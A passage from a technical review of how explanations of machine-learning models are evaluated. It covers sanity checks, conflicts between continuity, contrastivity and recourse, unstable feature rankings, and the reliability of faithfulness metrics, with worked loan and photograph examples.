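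Although Subhash and colleagues don't list contrastivity, it appears in one of their definitions of faithfulness. This definition requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline *x*₀:

$$\sum_i e_i(f, x) = f(x) - f(x_0)$$

They point out that an explanation can only satisfy this if it takes account of the "foil or baseline". For the refused applicant, the attributions must add up to 1 if the baseline is someone with nothing, and to −1 if it is the accepted borrower with ratings of 2, so an attribution can be faithful for one comparison and wrong for the other.

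The properties have received very unequal attention. Dembinsky and colleagues found 18 groups of scores that directly target faithfulness, 12 for plausibility, six for continuity and two for consistency. Contrastivity has no heading of its own, but two groups have the word in their names, and the review counts both under plausibility.

These counts don't show how well researchers can measure each property. Dembinsky and colleagues note that one strong score may be better than several weak ones, and they take the variety of faithfulness scores as a sign that none is generally accepted.

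### Scrambling the weights and the labels

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests they called sanity checks. Lists of criteria differ in how they classify them. Subhash and colleagues describe how both tests work.

In the weight test, the researcher replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the heatmaps for the same picture before and after. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the whole network at once, each layer on its own, and more and more layers, starting with the last. They compared heatmaps by the ranking of their pixels and by two measures of visual similarity. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so if the heatmap hardly changes, it can't have been showing what the network learned.

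In the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training pictures, so that a photograph of a cat may be labelled "lorry", and trains a second network of the same design on the mislabelled pictures. Nauta and colleagues note that large networks can memorise such labels but do no better than guessing on new pictures. The heatmap for a new picture should therefore differ between this network and one trained on the true labels.

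In the label test, the heatmaps from SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed greatly, as they should. Those from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation (another method that works backwards from the output) were visually ambiguous, so a viewer could have mistaken the heatmap of a network trained on meaningless labels for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues suspected several causes. The design of a network may shape its heatmaps whatever it has learned, and some methods may act as edge detectors. In methods that multiply gradients by pixel values, the picture itself may dominate the result. An invented picture with four pixels shows how strong this last effect can be:

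| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gradient × brightness, trained | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Gradient × brightness, scrambled | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.04 |

The two sets of gradients have a correlation of −0.95, so scrambling has almost reversed them. Multiplying them by the brightness raises the correlation to 0.83, and both heatmaps show two bright pixels and two dark ones.

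This may not be a failure. The most important pixel did change, from the first to the second. And compared with an all-black baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing in either network, so it should stay dark. A heatmap that looks similar after scrambling is therefore a reason to investigate. Checking the numbers may reveal that the explanation did respond to the model, but most users see only the picture and could miss the change.

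Passing the weight test is even weaker evidence that an explanation is correct. Nauta and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and recommend scrambling the weights several times in case two heatmaps are similar by chance.

The program that copies the applicant's ratings fails both tests because it never uses the model. But suppose another program seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and the name of the class, then draws a heatmap of noise. Scrambling the weights or retraining on shuffled labels changes the noise, so this program passes both tests. It is also repeatable, because the same network and class always produce the same seed, and discriminative, because a different class produces a different heatmap. It is perfectly continuous, because the heatmap doesn't depend on the picture. It fails implementation invariance, but DeepLIFT does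 too.

Sixt and colleagues later used the weight test and found that methods that give every class nearly the same heatmap also largely ignore the network's last layers. These heatmaps settle on a fixed pattern that depends on the layers near the input. The class and the last layers enter at the other end of the calculation, so they can do little more than change the overall brightness.

In the last section's example with two units per layer, the map for "cat" after five layers was (0.572, 0.428). If we replace the layer nearest the output with any other layer that has no negative entries and whose columns each add up to 1, the first number stays between 0.567 and 0.575. For these methods, ignoring the class and ignoring the last layers are the same defect, and a researcher could find it by testing either contrastivity or faithfulness.

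This overlap helps explain why the reviews classify the tests differently. Nauta and colleagues put the weight test under correctness and the label test under contrastivity, because the label test checks whether an explanation depends on the relationship between inputs and labels. Dembinsky and colleagues put both under faithfulness. Subhash and colleagues put both under sensitivity, together with the continuity scores, because they all alter something and measure how much the explanation changes. They have to add that a large change is good in these two tests but bad when the input is only slightly altered.

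Both tests seem to fit best under faithfulness. The label test compares two networks, so it doesn't check whether a method explains why one network chose "cat" rather than "dog". Someone could use it to argue that a method is contrastive without ever comparing the explanations for two outcomes.

### Which differences matter

Two lists of criteria differ only in wording if the same explanation methods would pass and fail under both. "Continuity", "stability" and "robustness" mostly differ in this way, as do "coherence" and "plausibility". Where a list puts the weight test also doesn't affect which methods pass it. Other differences between lists do change which methods pass.

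The clearest case is agreement across models, which Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec expect and Dembinsky and colleagues reject. The letter that gives everyone income as the reason meets this standard, even though a faithful method can fail it.

The lists also differ on whether matching the model's outputs is enough for faithfulness. Subhash and colleagues define the faithfulness of a stand-in model by how closely its outputs match the original's, and Dembinsky and colleagues include such scores among the 18. Nauta and colleagues treat them as measures of a kind of completeness. If the researcher tested the tree that uses insurance only on the bank's records, it would get a perfect score. It would then do well on the first two lists, but Nauta and colleagues wouldn't count the score as evidence of correctness.

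The lists also differ in substance on how to treat incomplete explanations. Nauta and colleagues separate correctness, "nothing but the truth", from completeness, "the whole truth", so a heatmap that highlights one relevant pixel may be correct but incomplete. Dembinsky and colleagues combine the two as fidelity because they think an explanation that omits important features misrepresents the model.

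That is a problem for contrastive explanations, which deliberately omit whatever the fact and the foil share. "There are dots inside the spots" explains why the network chose "jaguar" rather than "leopard", but it leaves out the spots, which contributed most of the score. The explanation is a complete answer to the question but a seriously incomplete account of the whole score. A fair test of fidelity therefore has to specify the foil first.

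Dembinsky and colleagues include contrastivity in plausibility because people expect explanations of different things to differ. This classification fits the leopard and jaguar heatmaps, which are accurate but unhelpful. But it understates the problem with the methods that Sixt and colleagues studied, whose heatmaps lose nearly all the information about the class. Those heatmaps are unfaithful even if every user finds them convincing.

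## When the criteria cannot all be met

For some models, no explanation method can satisfy every criterion on these lists, which makes it harder to choose between them. Researchers have proved several results that show why, based on very different assumptions. The apparent conflict between continuity and contrastivity mostly disappears once we specify what each criterion compares.

### Two applicants on either side of the cut-off

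Suppose two applicants both have a payment rating of 3, but one earns £44,990 and the other £45,010. Their scores are 1.4997 and 1.5003, so the bank refuses the first and lends to the second. Continuity seems to require nearly the same explanation for both, because their incomes differ by only £20, but contrastivity seems to require different explanations because the outcomes differ.

Let *e*ₖ(*x*) be the explanation of outcome *k* for input *x*. Continuity compares explanations of the same outcome for different inputs, *e*ₖ(*x*) and *e*ₖ(*x′*), while contrastivity compares explanations of different outcomes for the same input, *e*ₐ(*x*) and *e*_b(*x*). A method can do well at both. Suppose we explain "grant" with the gradient of the score and "refuse" with its negative. Both applicants then get (1, 0) for "grant" and (−1, 0) for "refuse", so neither explanation changes between applicants,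 and the explanations of the two outcomes are 2 apart.

The clash returns if the software always explains whichever outcome the model predicted. The first applicant then gets (−1, 0) and the second (1, 0), which gives a continuity ratio of 3,000. A better method could not avoid this. Suppose that the explanations of *a* and *b* for the same input always differ by at least *D*, and that the explanation of a fixed outcome changes by at most *L* times the distance *r* between two inputs. If the model predicts *a* for *x* and *b* for *x′*, then

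$$\|e_a(x)-e_b(x')\| \;\ge\; \|e_a(x)-e_b(x)\| - \|e_b(x)-e_b(x')\| \;\ge\; D - Lr$$

The jump stays near *D* no matter how close the two applicants are. The explanations from a method that meets both criteria therefore have to jump wherever the predicted outcome changes.

Researchers often avoid the problem by comparing only neighbours with the same predicted class. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) keep this rule but consider it insufficient. They argue that a network can reach the same class through different internal computations, and that the explanation should then differ too. They propose dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal activations or output, instead of the change in the input.

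The output version can be badly misleading. The two nearly identical applicants have the same output under the max model, so this measure divides by almost zero and gives the gradient a very poor score, even though the gradient correctly shows that a different rating now determines the output.

The jump at the cut-off does little harm in practice. "Refused because your income was below £45,000" and "accepted because your income was above £45,000" express the same rule. Counterfactual explanations don't jump at the cut-off, because the nearest input with the opposite outcome has ratings of about (1.5, 3) for both applicants. They jump instead among people who all get the same decision.

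### Advice that has to jump

Recourse is a person's ability to change a decision by changing something about themselves. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022), Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved that explanations which offer recourse cannot always be continuous. One of their examples is software that accepts a profile photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness.

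Let *x* be the person's brightness minus the background's, on a scale where the software accepts the picture if *x*² is at least 1. A light face on a dark background passes, and so does a dark face on a light one. Suppose a user can change *x* by at most 1. The explanation is a single number φ(*x*), where a negative number means the user should lower *x* and a positive number means the user should raise it. Fokkema and colleagues call an explanation recourse sensitive if, whenever the user can reach an acceptable value, the sign of φ(*x*) points towards one within reach, regardless of the size of φ(*x*).

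At *x* = −0.5 the user can reach −1 but not 1, so φ(−0.5) must be negative. At *x* = 0.5 the reverse is true, so φ(0.5) must be positive. Everyone in between can reach −1 or 1, so φ must also be nonzero there. But a continuous function that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 must be zero somewhere between them, so no continuous explanation can give everyone correct advice.

Existing methods either give discontinuous explanations or fail to give useful advice. A counterfactual method points to the nearest acceptable value, so its advice jumps from "lower *x* by 1" to "raise *x* by 1" as *x* rises past 0. SmoothGrad's explanation of *x*² is 2*x*, which is continuous but equals 0 at *x* = 0, so it gives no advice there even though either change would work. When Fokkema and colleagues tried a photograph of this kind, every method they tested produced a flat heatmap. One version of LIME gave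 all the pixels a large positive value, but brightening the whole picture would leave the contrast unchanged.

SmoothGrad fails here at only one exact value of *x*, which may seem a small price. That is because the definition ignores the size of the advice. Suppose the explanation must also tell users how far to move, and its continuity ratio is at most *L*. Let −*a* be the last point with adequate advice to go left and *b* the first with adequate advice to go right. Between them φ has to rise by at least (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*), and it can rise by at most *L*(*a* + *b*), so

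$$a+b \;\ge\; \frac{2}{L+1}$$

Smoother explanations leave more users without a usable answer. The rejected pictures cover a range of length 2, and the advice is inadequate for at least half of that range when *L* = 1 and at least a tenth when *L* = 9.

The general theorem covers any number of features. It assumes that users care only about the model's output before and after the change, that some change in output would satisfy a user who isn't yet satisfied, and that users can move along some straight line longer than their reach. They may be free to change every feature, only a few, or only in certain directions. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and recourse sensitive.

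The theorem guarantees one such model for every reach, but a given model may not have the conflict. In the photograph example, the conflict arises only if the reach is at least 1 and less than 2. With a reach of 0.8, users between −0.2 and 0.2 cannot get their picture accepted, so φ can pass through zero there without misleading anyone. With a reach of 2, everyone with a rejected picture can get to 1, so "raise *x*" is correct advice for all of them. Fokkema and colleagues still expect the problem in most models people use, including decision trees and neural networks.

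### Ways round the recourse theorem

One solution is to use a simpler model. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual is both continuous and recourse sensitive if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays in the set. Our bank's model qualifies, because it accepts applicants whenever both ratings are at least 1.5. The advice is to raise any rating below 1.5 to 1.5, which changes smoothly from one applicant to the next. The max model with the same cut-off doesn't qualify, because it accepts (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) but rejects the point halfway between them. Its advice can change abruptly between similar applicants. An applicant with ratings of (1.00, 0.99) should raise the first rating by 0.5, while one with (0.99, 1.00) should raise the second by the same amount.

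Another option is to explain the decisions using a different concept, such as contrast. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected photograph, and it doesn't change abruptly at *x* = 0, because contrast depends on *x*² and not on the sign of *x*. This seems the best solution for the photographs, but someone has to find a suitable concept, and there may not be one for a network with thousands of inputs.

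The jumps matter even though the inputs that have two equally near counterfactuals take up no volume. Users near any such input can each find someone very similar who gets very different advice.

The software could also list several options. In *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, Leofante and Potyka (2023) study a method that lists every counterfactual at most ε farther away than the nearest one. They prove that if two inputs are less than ε/2 apart and get the same decision, the nearest counterfactual of each is on the other's list. To see why, let *c* be the nearest counterfactual to *x*, at distance *d*, and let *x′* be at distance *r* from *x*. Then *c* is at most *d* + *r* from *x′*. The nearest counterfactual to *x′* is at least *d* − *r* away, because otherwise *x* would have a counterfactual closer than *c*. So *c* is at most 2*r* farther from *x′* than the nearest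 counterfactual is, and 2*r* is less than ε.

For a photograph with *x* = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the list contains both −1 and 1. It drops −1 only when *x* exceeds 0.05, and by then −1 is clearly the worse option. But the list also contains every value from 1 to 1.1, so it is infinitely long. Leofante and Potyka therefore built an approximate version that keeps only options that differ enough from each other. In their experiments it was more robust than DiCE, an established method for producing varied counterfactuals. A list can also include options the user cannot reach. At *x* = 0.01, getting to −1 takes a change of 1.01, slightly too much for a user who can change *x* by at most 1.

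If none of these solutions is available, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, because recourse is the purpose of such an explanation. This seems right, since a user gains nothing from getting the same advice as a neighbour if the advice doesn't work.

### Rankings that must survive retraining

A different conflict appears when developers retrain a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset. They define three demands:

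- Faithful: if one feature is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could have produced.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

("Complete" here has nothing to do with telling the whole truth about a model.)

The mortgage and insurance models show why these demands can conflict. A faithful ranking puts the mortgage first for the model that uses only the mortgage, and the insurance first for the other model. Stability requires the same ranking for both models, and completeness rules out a tie, so any ranking that meets both is unfaithful to one of the models. The general proof works the same way and needs only two equally good models that rank two features in opposite orders. The researchers had a computer check the proof.

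The proof is short, so the more interesting question is how often such models exist. Caraker and colleagues mostly study gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Once an early tree has used one of two correlated features, the other has little information left to add. Randomness in training can determine which feature is used first. If the two features are interchangeable, each ranks higher in half of the models, so any fixed ranking of the two is wrong for the other half.

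They derive the formula 1/(1 − ρ²) for how many times more often the trees use the favoured feature, where ρ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but the ratio in their simulations was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. In random forests, whose trees are trained independently, the imbalance should shrink as the number of trees grows.

Correlated features reverse order only if they are also similar in importance. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, yet their order stayed stable because age was about three times as important. The paper's subtitle, which rules out such rankings whenever features are correlated, is therefore too strong.

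Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features' importance in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

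The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. But the test can also raise false alarms. It flags a pair if at least three of the 20 models reverse it, so a pair that reverses in only 5% of models would be flagged about 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 30 such pairs would have roughly a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why datasets with many features did so badly.

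Some of the reversals are nevertheless substantial. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell size swapped ranks 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their average importances were close, at 0.940 and 0.901, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of about 0.26 across models, so two models could each rank a different measure clearly higher. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of the refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

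### Averages, ties and groups

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. A developer trains perhaps 25 models, averages the importance of each feature, and reports a tie between two features if the average gap between them is small compared with how much it varies between models. In a German credit dataset, averaging reduced the reversal rate for one pair of features from 40% to 0%. For the two measures of cell size, the averages of 25 models still reversed order about 30% of the time, and the reversals stopped only with 50 models. Reporting a tie is more sensible for such a pair.

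This is an improvement only if a ranking should survive retraining, which is the disputed demand for agreement across models applied to rankings. A customer whom the bank has refused wants to know about the model that made the decision. If that model uses only the insurance, an average that ranks the insurance and the mortgage equally is wrong about it, and a customer who relies on that ranking and cancels the insurance will lose the whole score. Caraker and colleagues accept that their theorem concerns the set of equally good models, not the one in use. For debugging, they recommend showing the single model's values with a warning.

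They also argue that SHAP audits for discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, because a different random seed could reverse the verdict. This is a good reason not to judge a lender's whole training procedure by one model. But if the model in use penalises a postcode, the lender can't excuse this by saying a retrained model might have used something else.

For the scientist looking for disease genes, by contrast, a tie is the honest result if equally good models disagree about two of them.

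Explaining correlated features as a group may suit both purposes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups instead. In the bank's case, a customer with both a mortgage and insurance scores 1 point more than a customer with neither, whichever of the two models the bank uses. Attributing 1 point to mortgage and insurance together is therefore faithful to each model and stays the same after retraining, without any averaging. The customer still can't tell from this whether cancelling the insurance is safe, because that depends on which model is in use.

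### Attributions that cannot tell up from down

Popular methods can also fail at a question about a single model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that satisfy two axioms, completeness and linearity. Completeness, used here in yet another sense, is the last section's rule that attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline consists of several inputs). Linearity requires that, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

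A user might want to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Suppose a score depends only on how much a person has borrowed before, *x*, in units of £10,000. Compare two models:

$$f(x)=\tfrac{x}{2},\qquad g(x)=\min\!\left(\tfrac{3x}{2},\; 2-\tfrac{x}{2}\right)$$

Under *f*, more borrowing always raises the score, while under *g* it raises the score up to £10,000 and then lowers it. Both models give a score of 1 to someone who has borrowed £20,000 and 0 to someone who has borrowed nothing. Any complete method with a baseline of no borrowing must therefore attribute +1 to borrowing under both models, even though borrowing a little more would raise the score under *f* and lower it under *g*.

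The theorem generalises this trick. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, we can build a model that behaves that way and depends only on the feature in question. We then adjust the model's values away from the input until its average over the baseline gives the chosen attribution. The two axioms require every other feature's attribution to be 0, so a model that rises near the input and one that falls there can have exactly the same attributions.

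Suppose a user applies a rule to the attributions that concludes "falling" with probability *p*. That probability is the same for both models, so the rule is right about the falling model with probability *p* and about the rising one with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are, and a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

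This theorem concerns what users can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, which is wrong because SHAP has both.

It is also a worst-case result. The user would fail on some pair of models, but might do better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range to see how the networks responded, then checked whether the attributions could predict the response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

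For small enough changes, the gradient gives the correct answer. In the borrowing example it is ½ for *f* and −½ for *g*. For larger changes, the researchers recommend running the model on the changed input. Someone who wants to know what another £5,000 of borrowing would do needs only one run. Questions about many features at once need many more runs. For example, it takes about 20,000 runs to test whether a network responds to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, with at least a 90% chance of detecting the response if there is one.

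The attribution of +1 still correctly explains why the person scores higher than someone who has never borrowed, but it is a mistake to read it as advice. An attribution of 0 can be misread in a similar way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the results. But a feature can have an attribution of 0 because its effects cancel out between the baseline and the input, and changing it can still matter a great deal.

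### What each result assumes

| Demands in conflict | Main assumption | What a critic could drop |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity and contrastivity | The software explains the predicted outcome | The rule that the explained outcome follows the prediction |
| Continuity and recourse (Fokkema and colleagues) | Users get one explanation each, and neighbours need opposite advice | Continuity, or the limit of one explanation |
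| Faithful, stable and complete rankings (Caraker and colleagues) | Equally good models rank two features in opposite orders | Stability for a single decision; completeness for a scientific finding |
| Completeness and linearity, and correct answers about nearby changes (Bilodeau and colleagues) | The model may be any in a flexible class, and the user sees only the attributions | The two axioms, or the use of attributions for this question |

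Some of the assumptions are stronger than others. Every classifier has places where its prediction changes, so the conflict in the first row is unavoidable for software that explains the predicted outcome. The recourse theorem matters only near inputs where the advice has to change direction. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies at every input, but it concerns models that the user cannot rule out, and a user who knows that the model is linear can rule out all the problematic ones. Whether equally good models reverse a ranking depends on the dataset, and a developer can investigate this by retraining.

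Requirements that concern only the form of the explanation are the easiest to drop. If two changes would each get a photograph accepted, listing both is more informative than giving just one. Similarly, reporting a tie between two features is better than ranking them arbitrarily. Continuity and stability are harder to give up, because people rely on them when they compare cases or plan ahead. But when either conflicts with a true answer about the model that made the decision, the true answer should usually take priority.

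An applicant who spends a year acting on the bank's explanation may still face a retrained model. If the new model differs from the old one, no explanation method can guarantee advice that is true of the old model and also works with the new one. The bank could solve this problem by promising to judge the new application with the old model.

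## Do the scores measure the criteria?

A faithfulness score may be affected by things other than faithfulness, depending on how it is computed. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 41 groups of scores from 362 publications. Yet in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) were surprised at how little effort had gone into checking how well such scores perform.

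In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues borrowed two terms from psychological testing. A score is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid, while one that shows a different weight every minute is neither. Researchers can't check validity directly without known correct answers, so most studies check reliability instead.

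### Deleting features in order of importance

The idea behind a deletion score is that the output should fall when the model loses a feature it relied on. The researcher computes the score in four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as 0 or black, and record the model's new output.
3. Do the same to the next feature, without restoring the earlier ones, and continue until none is left.
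4. Plot the output against the share of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the explanation put the important features first, the output falls quickly and the area is small. Tomsett and colleagues use a version in which higher is better. It averages the fall in output over *L* removals, where *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after *k* of them:

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

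An insertion score reverses the procedure by starting from a blank or blurred input and restoring the top features first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

All these results depend on the neutral value. Suppose a bank rates applicants by *f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, where *x*₁ is income and *x*₂ is savings minus debts. An applicant with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.4 gets a score of 1.8. The bank could replace a removed feature with 0 or with its customers' average, which is 0.8 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂.

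| Replacement | Fall without *x*₁ | Fall without *x*₂ | Area if *x*₁ goes first | Area if *x*₂ goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Averages | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.45 | 1.15 |

The explanation that ranks *x*₁ first scores better when the test replaces values with zeros, and the one that ranks *x*₂ first scores better when it uses averages. Both replacements are reasonable, since they compare the applicant with different people. Integrated gradients gives (1, 0.8) with a baseline of zeros, which scores better on the first test, and (0.2, 0.8) with a baseline of averages, which scores better on the second. In this example, the score shows only whether the explanation and the test used the same baseline.

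Tomsett and colleagues found that researchers measuring faithfulness had replaced pixels with various values, mostly without giving a reason, and that the choice could significantly change the score. Even within one large benchmark, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), some faithfulness scores use black pixels, others use random values and another uses the average colour.

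The main fault of deletion scores is that they feed the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. If a network was trained only on whole photographs, blacking out a third of the pixels in one may change the output for reasons that have little to do with the missing information. The black patches add a new pattern, which the network might misidentify.

The same problem arises for the bank whose customers have home insurance exactly when they have a mortgage. Deleting only the insurance creates a customer unlike any the bank has, and the deletion score then depends on how the model happens to treat that customer.

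### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on pictures with gaps, if it is less accurate than the original, the missing pixels must have contained useful information. They trained five networks for each explanation method at each level of removal, to average out the randomness of training. Testing ten methods at nine levels would therefore take 450 networks.

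ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, but the explanation was about the original one. Suppose the bank's model uses only the mortgage, and an explanation correctly shows this. If we delete the mortgage column and retrain, the new model will learn to use the insurance and be just as accurate. The correct explanation then gets no credit under ROAR, and neither would one that wrongly identified the insurance. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

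ROAR therefore shows where the data contain information about the answer. This could be what a scientist looking for disease genes wants to know, but an applicant refused a loan needs to know which information the bank's model used.

Photographs often contain redundant pixels because neighbouring pixels are so similar. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Two methods with smooth heatmaps did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, so they blurred their own heatmaps, and the gap mostly disappeared.

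Blurring a heatmap adds no information about the network. The score probably improves because removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out whole patches, while a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which the new network can infer what is missing. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this bias towards blurry maps is persistent. The bias also affects ROAD (remove and debias), a score that takes less compute because it fills the gaps with estimates from the surrounding pixels instead of retraining.

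### Settings that decide the winner

Continuity scores have a similar problem, because the researcher has to decide how far away a "similar" input may be. For the bank that scores applicants by the higher of two ratings, we can compare the plain gradient with SmoothGrad (σ = 0.1) on the applicant with ratings of (1.00, 0.99). We use max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a radius *r*. At *r* = 0.005, the gradient doesn't change, while SmoothGrad's explanation changes by up to 0.03, so the gradient scores better. At *r* = 0.02, the gradient can switch from one rating to the other, a change of 1.41, while SmoothGrad's explanation changes by up to 0.11, so SmoothGrad scores better. A researcher who reported only one radius could recommend either method, depending on the radius chosen.

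Stability scores also depend on how we measure distance. If an attribution changes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the straight-line distance is only 0.03, but the top feature changes. A change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) is fifteen times as large but leaves the top feature the same. Which explanation counts as more stable depends on whether we compare values or rankings. Distances between inputs also depend on units, since a £10 difference in income is 10 in pounds and 0.01 in thousands of pounds.

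The treatment of signs, which changed the contrastivity score in the earlier loan example, can also decide which method wins. Suppose method A gives the explanations from that example, (0.2, −0.1) for "grant" and (−0.2, 0.1) for "refuse", while method B gives (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). The distance between each method's two explanations is:

| Treatment of signs | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
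| Keep them | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Use absolute values | 0 | 0.14 |
| Set negative values to 0 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Klein and colleagues kept only positive attributions because some of the methods in their benchmark cannot produce negative ones. This makes the comparison fairer to those methods, but it discards evidence against an outcome, which other methods were designed to show.

### How much the scores disagree

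Tomsett and colleagues ran one of the early tests of the scores themselves. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and applied four explanation methods, plus an edge detector as a control. They scored the heatmaps by deletion, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. They also used a score that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the changes in output with the attributions. Each score had two versions, one replacing pixels with the average colour and one with random colours.

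They treated each picture as a judge who ranks the explanation methods, and measured the agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's α:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An α of 1 means the score ranks the methods the same way on every picture, and an α of 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. The paper concluded that the scores could be statistically unreliable and did not all measure the same thing.

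A low α can occur even when the score is sound, because one method may be better on some pictures and worse on others. But when α is low, a method's average over thousands of pictures is weak evidence about the quality of a particular heatmap, which is what a doctor with one scan has to judge.

The LATEC benchmark by Klein and colleagues is much larger. It applies 17 explanation methods to three kinds of data (photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds), with three datasets and three networks for each. The researchers used 20 scores: eleven for faithfulness, six for robustness (their term for continuity) and three for complexity. This made 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and score.

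For each explanation method, the researchers tested whether the different scores for one criterion agreed on the method's rank significantly more than random ranks would. On images, the scores usually agreed on the ranks of KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients (which averages integrated gradients over many baselines) and a SHAP version of DeepLIFT. For four other methods, including ordinary DeepLIFT, they agreed in only about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected from random ranks.

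The scores seem better at identifying the best and worst methods than at ranking those in between. On images, most faithfulness scores placed KernelSHAP near the bottom and the other two methods near the top. This is partly an artifact of ranking, because a method near either end of a list has less room to move.

Klein and colleagues also investigated why scores disagree. One cause is that a score can work in the same way as an explanation method. Occlusion explains a prediction by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the output falls. It ranked third of the 17 methods on images under a deletion score that removes patches, but fifteenth under one that removes single pixels. If the patches are the same size and don't overlap, the patch-based score nearly repeats the calculation that produced the explanation.

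They propose ranking the methods on every score and reporting the average rank and its spread. On this basis they recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice, calling it consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. "Consistently" is too strong, because its average faithfulness rank was 5.7 of 17 on images but 8.0 of 14 on point clouds, slightly worse than the middle.

Averaging also gives extra weight to any approach that has many similar scores. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 scores and found some so highly correlated that they may be redundant.

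Agreement between scores doesn't show that they measure the criterion. LATEC's three complexity scores agreed almost perfectly, but they rated Grad-CAM's compact patches as more complex than scattered dots. The scores treat every pixel separately, so a solid block of 100 pixels counts as more complex than 50 pixels scattered across the picture. Klein and colleagues find this counter-intuitive and recommend new scores or user studies.

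### Testing the scores themselves

Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a framework for testing scores without knowing the right explanations. They alter the picture or the network's weights, compute a new explanation and score it again. If the change is too small to affect the predicted class, a good score should stay about the same and rank the explanation methods in the same order. If the change is large enough to alter the predicted class, the score should become clearly worse. The framework averages four such measurements to give a number between 0 and 1.

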